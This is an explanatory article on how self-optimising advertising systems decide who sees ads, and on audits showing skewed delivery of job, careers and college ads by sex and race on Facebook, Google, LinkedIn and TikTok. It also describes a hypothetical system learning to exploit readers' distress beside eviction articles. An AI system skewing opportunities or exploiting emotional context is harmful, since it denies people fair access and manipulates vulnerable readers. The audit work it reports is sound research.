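# Unfair delivery and manipulative use of context in self-optimising advertising systems

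## How an automated system decides which ad a person sees

Online advertising pays for a large part of the web, and software buys and sells most of it. When somebody opens a news article or a social media feed, an auction takes place just before the page appears, and the winner's ad fills the space. Each showing of an ad to one person is called an impression. Self-optimising advertising systems also measure what each impression led to and change bids, placements or wording in response, without a person approving each change.

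Such a system can do harm that nobody intended. Häglund and Björklund (2022) surveyed contextual advertising, which chooses ads by the content around them, such as an article or a video, instead of by a stored profile of the reader. They concluded in *AI-Driven Contextual Advertising* that giving these systems control to make ads more effective "can lead to unfair ad delivery and manipulative use of context". As an example of unfair delivery, they cite ads for science and technology careers that reached men more than women. Their example of manipulation is a system that learns to place ads beside articles about forced evictions and so profits from the reader's emotional state.

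Field studies by other researchers support the part of the warning about fairness, but the eviction case is hypothetical, and the paper names no system that has done it. Björklund co-founded Adlede, a company that sells contextual advertising to clients such as IKEA and American Express, and so has both inside knowledge of the practice and a commercial interest in it. The 2024 journal version of the paper keeps the title *AI-Driven Contextual Advertising* but has a new subtitle about relevant messages without personal data, and its abstract no longer contains the warning.

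### From page request to recorded result

When a reader clicks on a news story, the publisher's server requests bids for the ad space on the page through an ad exchange, a marketplace that connects publishers with software bidding for advertisers. The request carries data about the reader, the article, or both. The highest bidder supplies an ad, and the server builds it into the page before sending the page to the reader. Häglund and Björklund say the whole transaction takes about 300 milliseconds. Google alone serves 29.8 billion impressions a day, according to the journal version.

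On Facebook and Instagram, Meta owns the pages, runs the auction and usually sets the bids as well. Scoring every ad for every person would take too long, so Meta works in stages. Its retrieval software cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024), and larger models then rank these. Meta (2026) reported that some of the ranking models are now on the scale of large language models. They still produce a ranking in under a second, because the software routes each request to a model whose size suits the person's "context and intent".

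The remaining ads compete on a score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's rule, which in slightly simplified wording is:

Total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality score

The bid stands for what the advertiser would pay for the action it wants, such as a click, a purchase or a job application. The predicted action rate is the system's estimate of how likely this person is to take that action if shown this ad. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its image and text.

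The expected value of an impression is the price of an action multiplied by its probability. On the open exchanges, bidding software can calculate this before it enters the auction. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) sets the base bid at the predicted action rate times the advertiser's goal for cost per action. To predict that rate, the paper arranges past results in a tree, with the category of advertiser near the top, then the advertiser, the campaign and the individual ad, and calculates a rate at every level. An ad with almost no history can then start from the rates for its campaign, advertiser or category. For Google's display auction, *About the Display Network ad auction* lists similar inputs: bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

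Here is one auction with three ads and invented figures, with the quality score expressed in dollars so that the sum works.

| Ad and desired action | Bid per action | Predicted action rate | Bid × rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse employer, job application | $20 | 0.5% | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.11 |
| Shoe shop, purchase | $5 | 2% | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| College, enquiry | $40 | 0.2% | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.10 |

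The shoe shop wins with the lowest of the three bids. It ties with the employer on expected value but has a higher quality score. The college offers eight times as much per action but comes last, because the system predicts only one enquiry from every 500 people like this one.

A second person then opens the same page, and the system predicts a 1% chance that this person will apply for the warehouse job. The employer's score rises to $0.21, and its ad wins. The employer named the same price and audience for both people, and the difference in the system's predictions alone determined which of them saw the job.

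After the auction the system records whether the person clicked, bought or applied, and that result feeds the next round of predictions.

### Who makes which choice

The employer in the example chose who might see the ad, say adults within 30 miles of the warehouse. This choice is called targeting, and the people who match it are the eligible audience. Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which people in that audience actually see the ad. If the budget covers a tenth of them, the platform picks the tenth. The people an ad reaches therefore reflect both the advertiser's targeting and the platform's prediction algorithms, as *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains. Delivery can favour one demographic group even when the targeting favours none.

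Advertisers seldom set a price for each person. On Meta they generally set a budget, and automated bidding chooses a bid for every impression to get the most clicks or sales for the money. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the scoring rule, including the bid, and that the advertiser can see none of them. Meta also does not report what it bid or charged to show an ad to any one person.

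Placement is where the ad appears, which can be in the main feed, in search results, between short videos, or in another company's app. The last choice is the wording, which advertisers used to write themselves. Google's software now writes headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's website and older ads. Meta's AI also edits ads, and Meta's new terms make the advertiser responsible for the edits, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026).

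These choices interact. Rewording an ad changes who is likely to click, which changes the predicted action rates and therefore who sees the ad, even if the advertiser leaves the targeting unchanged.

### Learning by trial and error

Häglund and Björklund describe the learning as reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for each and increasingly chooses those that scored well. The system models how the chance of a click depends on features of the impression, such as the topic of the article. Each auction it wins adds one observation. When an impression leads to a click, the system predicts a higher chance of clicks on similar impressions, bids more for them and spends more of its budget on them, which leaves less for the rest.

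The system can find patterns that no marketer suggested. In the paper's example, it may discover that ads for hiking equipment do well beside articles about stress management, and it can use that pattern without any explanation of why it holds. A model trained in one campaign can also be used in later campaigns for similar ads. Häglund and Björklund see a drawback in models built on neural networks, because it is hard to tell why they produce the results they do. Such models may pick up a discriminatory pattern, and the advertiser may never notice.

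Learning costs money, since the system must buy impressions in an untried setting to find out how it performs. Early results are also unreliable. If one person in a hundred clicks in a certain placement, a first batch of 100 impressions will still bring no clicks about 37% of the time, and a system that judged on that batch would abandon a good placement. Accidental clicks make the data less reliable still. Häglund and Björklund cite 2019 work by Tolomei and colleagues, who found that filtering out such clicks strongly improved the trained model.

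The feedback also has gaps that more data of the same kind will not fill. The system can record a click at once, but people's opinion of a brand may change slowly over many impressions, and the effect of any single impression may be almost undetectable. Häglund and Björklund treat this as a problem for advertisers, who would like to optimise for reputation but cannot easily do so.

Information about how the purchase affected the buyer is also missing. Google says its current search automation needs conversion-based bidding to work effectively, and a conversion is whatever action the advertiser has chosen to count. A loan that rescues a small business and a loan taken out in a panic that the borrower cannot repay can both be recorded as one conversion of equal value. An advertiser could send back later outcomes, such as refunds, if it tracked them, but it often does not know whether the purchase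 was good for the buyer.

Meta (2025) describes its main advertising model as optimising "both user and advertiser objectives". The quality assessment in its ad auction draws on users' past feedback and on whether the content is appropriate, so the audience's reactions have some influence on which ads are shown. But people react to an ad before they have used the product, and they can enjoy an ad for something that may turn out to be bad for them.

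### What advertisers still control in late 2026

Meta sells its advertising automation under the name Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of pictures and text, and Meta's software decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. In the second quarter of 2026, Advantage+ passed an annual revenue rate of $75 billion, nearly a third of Meta's annualised advertising revenue for that quarter.

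That revenue figure comes from PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* (2026), an advertising trade press article that also describes how Meta reduced advertisers' manual controls. In January 2025 Meta stopped advertisers from excluding people by detailed interests and traits. In October 2025 it began allowing up to 5% of a sales or leads budget to go to each placement the advertiser had excluded, unless the advertiser opted out.

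Meta then began removing advertisers' option to exclude placements such as Facebook's search results. On 20 August 2026, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, reported that Meta was telling some advertisers that the option would be removed, without saying when. Within days, a marketer reported that it had gone from some accounts. By 12 October, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance*, Meta had removed placement controls for ads aimed at engagement, leads, app promotion or sales, but not for ads aimed at awareness or website traffic.

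Advertisers can still lower their bids for a placement, by at most 90%. In the auction above, that cut would take the shoe shop's bid from $5 to $0.50 and its total value from $0.13 to $0.04. The shop would lose to both rivals, but it would win any auction in which nobody else scored above $0.04. A lower bid therefore cannot guarantee that a company gets no impressions in a placement it must avoid for legal reasons. Advertisers can block particular publishers completely with a list, but PPC Land notes that these lists apply to a whole account, not to a single campaign.

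Meta justifies the change by saying that automatic placement works better. It cites an experiment in which automatic placement cut the cost per action by 11.7% on average, but it has not published the sample size or the dates, and the comparison group combines advertisers who had chosen very different placements. Meta also credits improvements in its ranking system with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*). These figures measure the results that the system is designed to improve, and do not measure who received the extra ads or how the extra buyers fared.

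Google has moved the same way in search advertising, where advertisers traditionally chose the keywords that would bring up their ads. Its AI Max feature finds more searches to show an ad on, writes text to suit each search, and sends the person to the page of the advertiser's site that it predicts will perform best. Digiday's *Google AI Max moves out of beta* described this as a move from a keyword-based auction to an intent-based one. Ervin (2026) announced in *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* that Google would automatically switch campaigns using certain older settings to AI Max from September 2026, and another group from February 2027.

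After the switch, advertisers who had only allowed Google to write headlines also get automatic matching to new searches unless they turn it off, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto-upgrade on September 1* (2026). The generated text runs only when Google predicts that it will perform better than the advertiser's own.

According to Google, advertisers using AI Max can exclude brands and web pages, delete generated text and switch off individual features. The evidence conflicts on whether leaving every feature on is worth the money. Google's internal data show 7% more conversions at a similar cost, but that compares the full set of AI Max features with its search matching alone, and it excludes retailers. An analysis of more than 250 retail campaigns in November 2025, cited by PPC Land, found that AI Max brought in roughly 35% less revenue per dollar of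 advertising than the traditional ways of matching ads to searches.

Some of Meta's competitors have instead given advertisers more control, at least over exclusions. In August 2025, Microsoft introduced lists that let an advertiser block up to 10,000 websites, and in December Amazon added categories of content that advertisers can exclude.

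## Skewed delivery and its causes

An ad can reach a lopsided audience even when the advertiser asked for everybody. Researchers call this skew: a difference between the make-up of the people who saw an ad and a stated baseline. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, set out how Meta measures it for its Variance Reduction System, which brings the delivered audience of certain ads closer to the eligible audience. In simplified form, for any one group:

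Delivery share = impressions of the ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of the ad

Skew = delivery share − baseline share

If 6,000 of an ad's 10,000 impressions go to men and the baseline is 50%, the skew towards men is 10 percentage points. With more than two groups, Meta adds up the sizes of the gaps between each group's share of impressions and its baseline, then halves the total. If the baseline is 50% white, 30% Black and 20% Hispanic, and the ad's impressions are split 60%, 25% and 15%, the gaps are 10, 5 and 5 points, and half their sum is 10. This means 10% of the impressions would have to go to people in a different group for the audience to match the baseline.

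Skew can only be measured against a chosen baseline. Meta uses the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads each person sees, so frequent users count for more than occasional ones. Advertisers may want a different baseline. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a Google campaign by a state agency that wanted its audience to match the state's population, half men and half women.

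The choice of baseline can determine whether delivery looks skewed. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists to Meta that held equal numbers of Black and white people. Meta matched more of the white people to accounts, so the eligible audience was about 43% Black. With the Variance Reduction System running, the audience that the ads reached was 42% Black. That share was 8 percentage points below the share of Black people on the lists, but only about 1 point below their share of the accounts that could have received the ads.

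### How an auction separates two groups

Corpus and Koenecke identify predicted relevance, competition and differing engagement rates as core causes of skew. Any one of them is enough to cause skew, and a small hypothetical auction shows how.

One cause of skewed delivery is predicted relevance. Each auction has a single winner, so a modest difference in predictions can produce a large difference in who sees an ad. For example, if an employer values a job application at $10 and the system predicts that 0.6% of men and 0.4% of women who see the ad will apply, the ad is worth a bid of 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman, leaving quality scores aside. If a rival bids 5 cents for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Only men see it, although the system predicted that they were just one and a half times as likely to apply. In real auctions,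 predictions vary within each sex and rivals' bids vary too, so the audience is usually lopsided rather than entirely of one sex.

The system can do this without a record of anyone's sex. Past clicks or page visits can act as a proxy, which is data that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated. Wrong predictions can also skew delivery. Perhaps 0.6% of women would apply too, but the software predicts a lower rate because earlier job ads drew few women. The employer then also loses out, because it misses applicants it would have paid to reach.

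Rivals' bids can also skew delivery when the predicted rates are equal. Suppose the predicted rate is 0.5% for both sexes, so the employer's ad is worth 5 cents whoever sees it. If rivals bid 4 cents for men and 6 cents for women, the job ad again reaches only men. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, describe this as a competitive spillover. When a company that wants only female customers bids for women, it raises the price of reaching them, so an advertiser that bids the same for both sexes shows its ad mostly to men.

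Baumann and colleagues model the platform's choice with a rule that covers both cases. The platform shows the ad if

p > β ÷ α

where p is the chance that the person clicks or applies, α is what the advertiser pays when that happens, and β is what the platform would gain by filling the space with something else. In the first auction the threshold is 5 cents ÷ $10, or 0.5%, which lies between the predictions for women and men. In the second, everybody's rate is 0.5%, but the threshold is 0.4% for men and 0.6% for women.

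They then simulated the rule on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose chances of clicking came from the same distribution, and raised β for women only. The proportion of men who saw the ad stayed the same while the proportion of women fell. The advertiser in this simulation paid 0.20 per click, so once the alternative was worth more than 0.20, the ad would not have been shown even to a woman who was certain to click.

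Better predictions would help the underrated women in the first case, but they would not remove a skew caused by real differences in how the groups respond. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 men and 40 out of 1,000 women would click on an ad, and that the software identifies them all correctly. If it shows the ad only to those 100 people, the audience is 60% men, even though men make up 50% of the eligible audience.

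In another of the simulations, the platform knows everyone's true chance of clicking and applies the same 3% threshold to all of them. Men click 4.8% of the time on average, and women 0.5% in the most unequal setting. Given the distributions that Baumann and colleagues used, about 16% of men and under 2% of women clear the threshold. This kind of skew is hard to remove because the platform earns more with it. Whether it is wrong depends partly on what the ad offers.

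### How early results shape later delivery

A system that learns as it goes can also turn a chance result into a lasting skew. Suppose 0.5% of both men and women would apply for the job, and the rival bids 4 cents for everyone. The employer's ad is worth 5 cents, so it should win every auction. But the system has to estimate the application rates from the first 1,000 impressions for each sex.

On average five of those women will apply, but about 26% of the time three or fewer will, by chance. The system then estimates the women's rate at 0.3% or less, bids 3 cents at most, and stops winning auctions for women. It collects no more data about them, so nothing corrects the estimate. If chance makes the men's rate look too high, the system does correct it, because the ad keeps running and fewer men apply than predicted. Chance is just as likely to make the system underestimate the men's rate.

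Using results from similar older ads as the starting point for a new ad limits the problem, but it also carries over any skew in those results. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies feedback loops of this general sort, in which an algorithm and its surroundings affect each other and a bias grows over time.

The size of a group also affects delivery. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, followed up Sweeney's finding that Google searches for typically Black names brought up more ads for criminal background checks. They bought search ads on 865 full names that are common mainly among either Black or white Americans. After six weeks, Google had shown significantly more of their ads on searches for Black names, although people clicked at virtually the same rate for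 both groups of names. Google's software tended to stop showing the ads once it had enough data to rate them as poor. This took longer for Black names because people searched for each one less often.

In their example, if the software needs 100 observations from each group before it drops a bad ad, it will have shown the ad to 33% of a group of 300 and to 3% of a group of 3,000. Here slow learning shows the smaller group more of an ad that hardly anybody wants. A second campaign, with ads about religious discrimination at work, produced the same pattern. The effect depends on the software learning about each name or group separately, so pooling results across names would presumably weaken it.

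### The science careers ad

*Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) provides the best-known field evidence on price. Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries that offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They targeted all adults and set the same maximum price per click for both sexes. The maximum was 20 cents at first, and they raised it to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, where the ad was reaching too few people. Facebook showed the ad to over 20% more men than women.

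| Age | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Men's share of the two | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 53% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 57% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 59% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 58% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 54% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
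| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 56% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Women clicked more often than men at every age, so the system cannot have been acting on an accurate prediction that women were less interested. Women also made up 54% of Facebook users in the United States, so the gap was not due to a shortage of women on the platform. Lambrecht and Tucker found no consistent pattern of wider gaps in countries where women had less schooling, less paid work or fewer legal protections.

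The remaining explanation was price. At the time, Facebook published suggested bids for each group, and these averaged about 5 cents more for women, compared with an overall mean of 45 cents. The difference was largest between the ages of 25 and 44, roughly where the ad's skew was largest. Data from an online retailer point to a possible reason. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket, which makes a woman's click worth more to a shop.

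This explanation could still hold even though the campaign paid practically the same for a click from a man as from a woman, 12.09 cents. The ad had the same maximum bid for everyone, so it may have lost the more expensive auctions for women, and the average price includes only auctions the ad won.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not see rival advertisers' bids or how the algorithm worked. The click rates also don't rule out another explanation, that Facebook's software wrongly predicted women would ignore an ad about engineering and so showed it to fewer of them. The women who did see the ad could still have clicked at a higher rate than the men.

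Smaller repeats in the United States also skewed towards men. Women received 36% of impressions on Google's display network and men 51%, with the rest unknown. On Twitter women received 44%, and on Instagram only 1,560 of about 11,000. Instagram was the one platform where women clicked less than men, and a click from a woman cost nearly twice as much as one from a man, so both price and engagement may have contributed to the skew there.

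### Budgets, pictures and job ads on Facebook

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) set out to separate the effect of price from that of an ad's content. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which received millions of impressions, and measured the make-up of the people each ad reached.

To test the effect of price, the researchers ran one ad to one kind of audience and changed only the daily budget, from $1 up to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all adults in the United States, and −0.73 when it targeted accounts matched to random phone numbers. Because the wording and picture stayed the same, this result supports the price explanation more firmly than the science careers ad could. An advertiser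 with a small budget can therefore reach a smaller share of women without making any choice about sex.

They then fixed the budget and varied the content, using one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics. With only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was 48% men, and the cosmetics ad reached one that was 40% men. Adding the headline and text made little difference. Adding the pictures shifted the bodybuilding ad's audience to over 75% men on average and the cosmetics ad's to over 90% women.

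In another run, the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had nearly reversed, while the rates at which men and women clicked had not changed significantly. People's reactions could hardly have caused such a quick change, which suggested that software was classifying the pictures.

Ali and colleagues took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. Viewers saw only a white square, but the image files still held the original data. When the ads were aimed at all adults in the United States, the invisible "male" pictures reached audiences that were around 60% men, compared with around 45% for the invisible "female" ones. There was no statistically detectable difference between the results for the invisible and visible pictures. No viewer could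 have preferred one white square to another, so the skew must have come from the software's prediction of who would be interested. This is about as clear a demonstration of predicted relevance as an outsider could get, although it does not show how the classifier worked or what data had trained it.

Job ads were also delivered unevenly. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five pictures, and targeted all the ads at the same audience at the same time with the same budget. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so they chose names from North Carolina's voter records so that region stood in for race, then estimated race from location.

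The lumber industry ads reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, an ad for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and one for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black. All the ads faced the same competitors for the same users, so differences in what rivals paid to reach each group cannot explain why the audiences differed between jobs.

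The housing ads show again why the baseline matters. Some reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others reached one that was 51% Black. The researchers also ran a plain ad with no housing content, and its audience was about as Black as the 72% group. Compared with the plain ad, the unusual result was the ad for cheap houses to buy, whose audience had a white share about 20 percentage points higher. A comparison with the uploaded lists, which were half Black and half white, would have made the 72% look skewed instead. Ali and colleagues warn against inferring skew from an uneven audience alone, since more people from one group may have accounts or be online at the time. They claimed skew only where ads run side by side and targeted at the same audience reached different people, a method now known as a paired-ad audit.

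Their results cover only their own ads, which they optimised for clicks and mostly ran on $20 a day, so they do not establish how platforms deliver lumber or housing ads in general. The results also predate Meta's Variance Reduction System. But the mechanisms they isolated still operate. Platforms still choose audiences by predicted response, and since 2019 they have taken over more of the choices that advertisers used to make.

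### Behaviour and device price on TikTok

Most of this research compares who receives a given ad. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) instead asked how many ads different accounts receive. They set up 56 automated TikTok accounts in March and April 2026, which watched a total of 80,169 videos, including 24,255 ads.

The first of two studies used 32 accounts on identical cheap phones. One set only scrolled, while the others liked, commented on or shared a random 10% of the videos they saw.

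| What the account did | Ads as a share of videos |
|---|---|
| Only scrolled | 25.7% |
| Commented | 25.9% |
| Liked | 30.8% |
| Shared | 35.2% |

The increases for liking and sharing were statistically significant. Commenting made no clear difference, possibly because the comments were random emojis and TikTok treated the accounts as odd.

The share of ads also rose the longer an account kept watching. Sabri and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may explain this. An account that reacts to one video in ten will react to more ads if it sees more ads, and TikTok may respond to those reactions by sending still more. Accounts that had reacted to more ads did tend to have a higher share of them (a correlation of 0.76), but one would expect this whether the reactions led to more ads or the ads led to more reactions.

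The second study used device price as a stand-in for income, with 24 accounts on three models of phone. Ads made up 33.9% of videos on an $80 phone, 31.5% on a $499 phone and 29.1% on a $924 phone. The pattern suggests that users of cheaper phones see more ads, but the effect of price was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for age, sex and the number of videos watched. The study also used only one model at each price, so some other difference between the phones could explain the pattern.

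Among ads that mentioned a percentage discount, the median discount was 45% on the cheapest phone and 20% on the most expensive. The larger discounts were not necessarily better deals, since many of these ads did not give the product's price. Ads made up 34.5% of the videos shown to accounts with a stated age of 26, significantly more than the 28.4% for accounts with a stated age of 46. Accounts with men's and women's names did not differ significantly, but a first name was the only clue to sex that TikTok had at sign-up.

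These results do not measure skew in the strict sense, because the researchers did not know which accounts each advertiser had made eligible. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their device, so a difference between phones could come from the advertisers' choices, the platform's, or both. The result for liking and sharing is more reliable, and it is relevant to how skew could arise without demographic data. If one group of people shares videos more than another, a system that responds to sharing will send that group more ads, even if it has no data on who belongs to the group.

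## Showing that the system itself caused the skew

A skewed audience is not enough to show that the advertising system caused the skew. Corpus and Koenecke studied a Google campaign that promoted a state website for people starting businesses. In the version that aimed for clicks, men received 55% of the impressions for which Google had inferred a sex, over 31 weeks in 2024. Men also clicked at a higher rate, which may have led Google's software to favour them. But more men may have typed in the relevant searches, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. Corpus and Koenecke had only the campaign's own results, so they could not isolate the cause.

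To show that the delivery system caused the skew, an outsider has to rule out every other possible cause. The advertiser may have targeted one group. More men than women may have been online while the ad ran. Competing advertisers may have made women more expensive to reach. With a job ad, the platform may have looked for qualified people, most of whom were men. The outsider cannot check most of this directly because platforms don't disclose their predictions, bids and user data.

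The paired-ad audit, which Ali and colleagues used on Facebook, avoids the problem by measuring only the difference in delivery between two ads run under the same conditions. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) extended the method to account for qualifications.

### How a paired-ad audit works

The auditor starts with two ads that differ in only one respect. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann advertised for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery delivery company Instacart. The two jobs need similar qualifications, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men (a figure from a company report in Britain), while more than half of Instacart's were women. The ads used neutral text, with a logo or a picture of an office. If a platform's software has learned who usually does each job, it should show the Domino's ad to relatively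 more men than the Instacart ad.

The auditor then needs a balanced audience and a way to tell who in it saw each ad. Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches, but LinkedIn reports only their county. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's name, county, sex, race and age. The researchers uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so a viewer's county revealed their sex. In some runs they swapped the two halves, which doubled the number of audiences they could use. Fresh audiences kept a platform from applying what it had learned in earlier runs about who was likely to respond. Each list held roughly 800,000 to 950,000 names, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of them to accounts.

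Next, both ads run at the same time, to the same audience, with the same budget and objective, so the same people are online for both ads and both face the same rival bidders.

Finally, the auditor compares the two ads' audiences with each other rather than with an even split. A balanced list does not guarantee a balanced audience, because a platform may match more of one group's names to accounts, as Meta did in the 2025 audit by Imana and colleagues. Paired ads avoid this problem because both should reach the same proportion of women if the system treats them alike, and the auditor does not need to know that proportion.

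### Telling a real gap from chance

Two identical ads would still reach slightly different audiences by luck. Auditors therefore calculate a z-score, which is the gap between the two ads divided by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the proportions of women in the two audiences, s is the proportion in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference, and auditors usually call such a result statistically significant.

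Suppose women receive 55% of one ad's 10,000 impressions and 48% of the other's 10,000. The combined proportion is 51.5%, and the formula's denominator is 0.00707. The gap is 7 percentage points, so z is 0.07 ÷ 0.00707, or about 9.9, which chance alone would almost never produce.

The calculation assumes that each impression came from a different person. If the 10,000 impressions of each ad went to 2,500 people who saw it four times each, the auditor has observed only 2,500 people per ad. The typical chance gap then doubles to 1.4 points and z falls to about 5. That is still a clear result, but a smaller gap might no longer be significant. For example, a gap of 2 points gives a z-score of 2.8 if the auditor counts impressions, but only 1.4 if the auditor counts people. Some people may also see both ads, though this probably makes the test more cautious, since the same person then adds to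 both audiences.

### Job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann ran three pairs of job ads in February 2021, each on three different audiences. They first set both platforms to find likely applicants, then repeated the Facebook runs with the "reach" objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The table gives the number of runs with a statistically significant difference in the proportion of women.

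| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women | Facebook, applicants | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellers) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

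When the ads were set to find applicants, Facebook showed the ad for the employer with more women to a higher proportion of women in all nine runs. The researchers counted impressions rather than people, so their z-scores are somewhat too high, but this can hardly explain the result. The sales ads on Facebook had z-scores of 11 or more. For a score of 11 to fall below the significance threshold, each person would have had to see the ad about 30 times, and each campaign's budget was only $50.

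Unlike earlier audits, this one compared two driving jobs that require similar qualifications, so Facebook could not defend the skew by pointing to differences in qualifications. Ali and colleagues had found that Facebook showed lumber jobs mostly to men and janitor jobs mostly to women. Facebook could have replied that more of the men had relevant experience, and United States employment law allows some preference for people with the qualifications that a job requires. In this audit, women may still have been more interested in working for Instacart, and Facebook's software may have predicted this correctly.

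The gaps were smaller with the reach objective, but most remained. An employer that asks the system to find applicants may therefore increase the skew, but the skew also occurs without that request.

On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs crossed the threshold, and only just, with a z-score of 2.15. With nine tests, there is a 37% chance of at least one such result even if the platform treats the two ads in each pair alike. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two sales ads reached more women in the run that crossed the threshold.

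However, the LinkedIn audiences were small, so the test could easily have missed a moderate skew. In one of the driver runs, women received 54.5% of the Instacart ad's impressions and 49.2% of the Domino's ad's. This 5-point gap is in the expected direction, but z is only about 1.6, because LinkedIn withheld the location of more than 40% of the impressions, leaving fewer than 500 usable ones for each ad. With audiences of that size, a gap must be about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. The results are good evidence that LinkedIn's delivery was less skewed than Facebook's, but only weak evidence that it had no skew.

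### College ads on Meta

The same three researchers then studied race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired for-profit colleges with public ones. In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges also have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. If Meta's software had learned from that history, it should show a for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black people.

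To make the offers as similar as possible, the researchers chose colleges that admitted about half of their applicants or more and taught part-time degrees online. Each audience held 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The Black voters came from different regions than the white voters, so the researchers could infer race from Meta's location reports. They then ran each pair of ads again with the regions swapped. This time they counted people instead of impressions, so that showing an ad to the same person repeatedly would not affect the results. Each ad reached between about 1,500 and 2,200 people.

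They first used neutral ads with a campus picture or a logo. They then used ads like those the colleges really ran, which showed a Black person for the for-profit college and a white person for the public one. The gaps in the table are the for-profit ad's share of Black viewers minus the public ad's, in percentage points, for the two runs of each pair.

| For-profit college (Black students) | Public college (Black students) | Gap, neutral ads | z | Gap, realistic ads | z |
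|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 6 and 7 | 4.1 and 4.6 | 10 and 11 | 6.0 and 6.3 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 3 and 2 | 2.1 and 1.3 | 12 and 13 | 7.3 and 7.4 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 4 and 5 | 2.7 and 3.1 | 9 and 12 | 5.5 and 6.8 |

Imana and colleagues tested for skew in one direction only, so the threshold was 1.64. Five of the six neutral runs exceeded it, as did all six realistic ones. Running many tests raises the odds of a false positive, but the conclusions held when the researchers applied a stricter threshold to allow for this.

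The neutral ads are the better test of what the system does by itself, because little besides the college's name and website differed within a pair. The realistic ads also differed in their pictures, so their larger gaps combine the effect of the college with the effect of the face shown. The larger gaps are probably closer to what happens when colleges advertise.

A further experiment paired ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser with ads for other universities. The US Department of Education had listed these three for-profit universities as sued or fined over deceptive marketing. Two of the three pairs showed a significant skew. In one run, Black people made up 52% of those who saw DeVry's ad and 44% of those who saw Colorado State's.

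Colleges are harder to match than driving jobs. The researchers acknowledge that Black and white people may differ in how well they know a college's brand or in whether they have relatives who went there, and that the study could not control for either difference. They tried to limit the problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to a large random sample of people in a state where none of the colleges is based. The audit later became the basis of a lawsuit against Meta.

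### When the auditor has to guess

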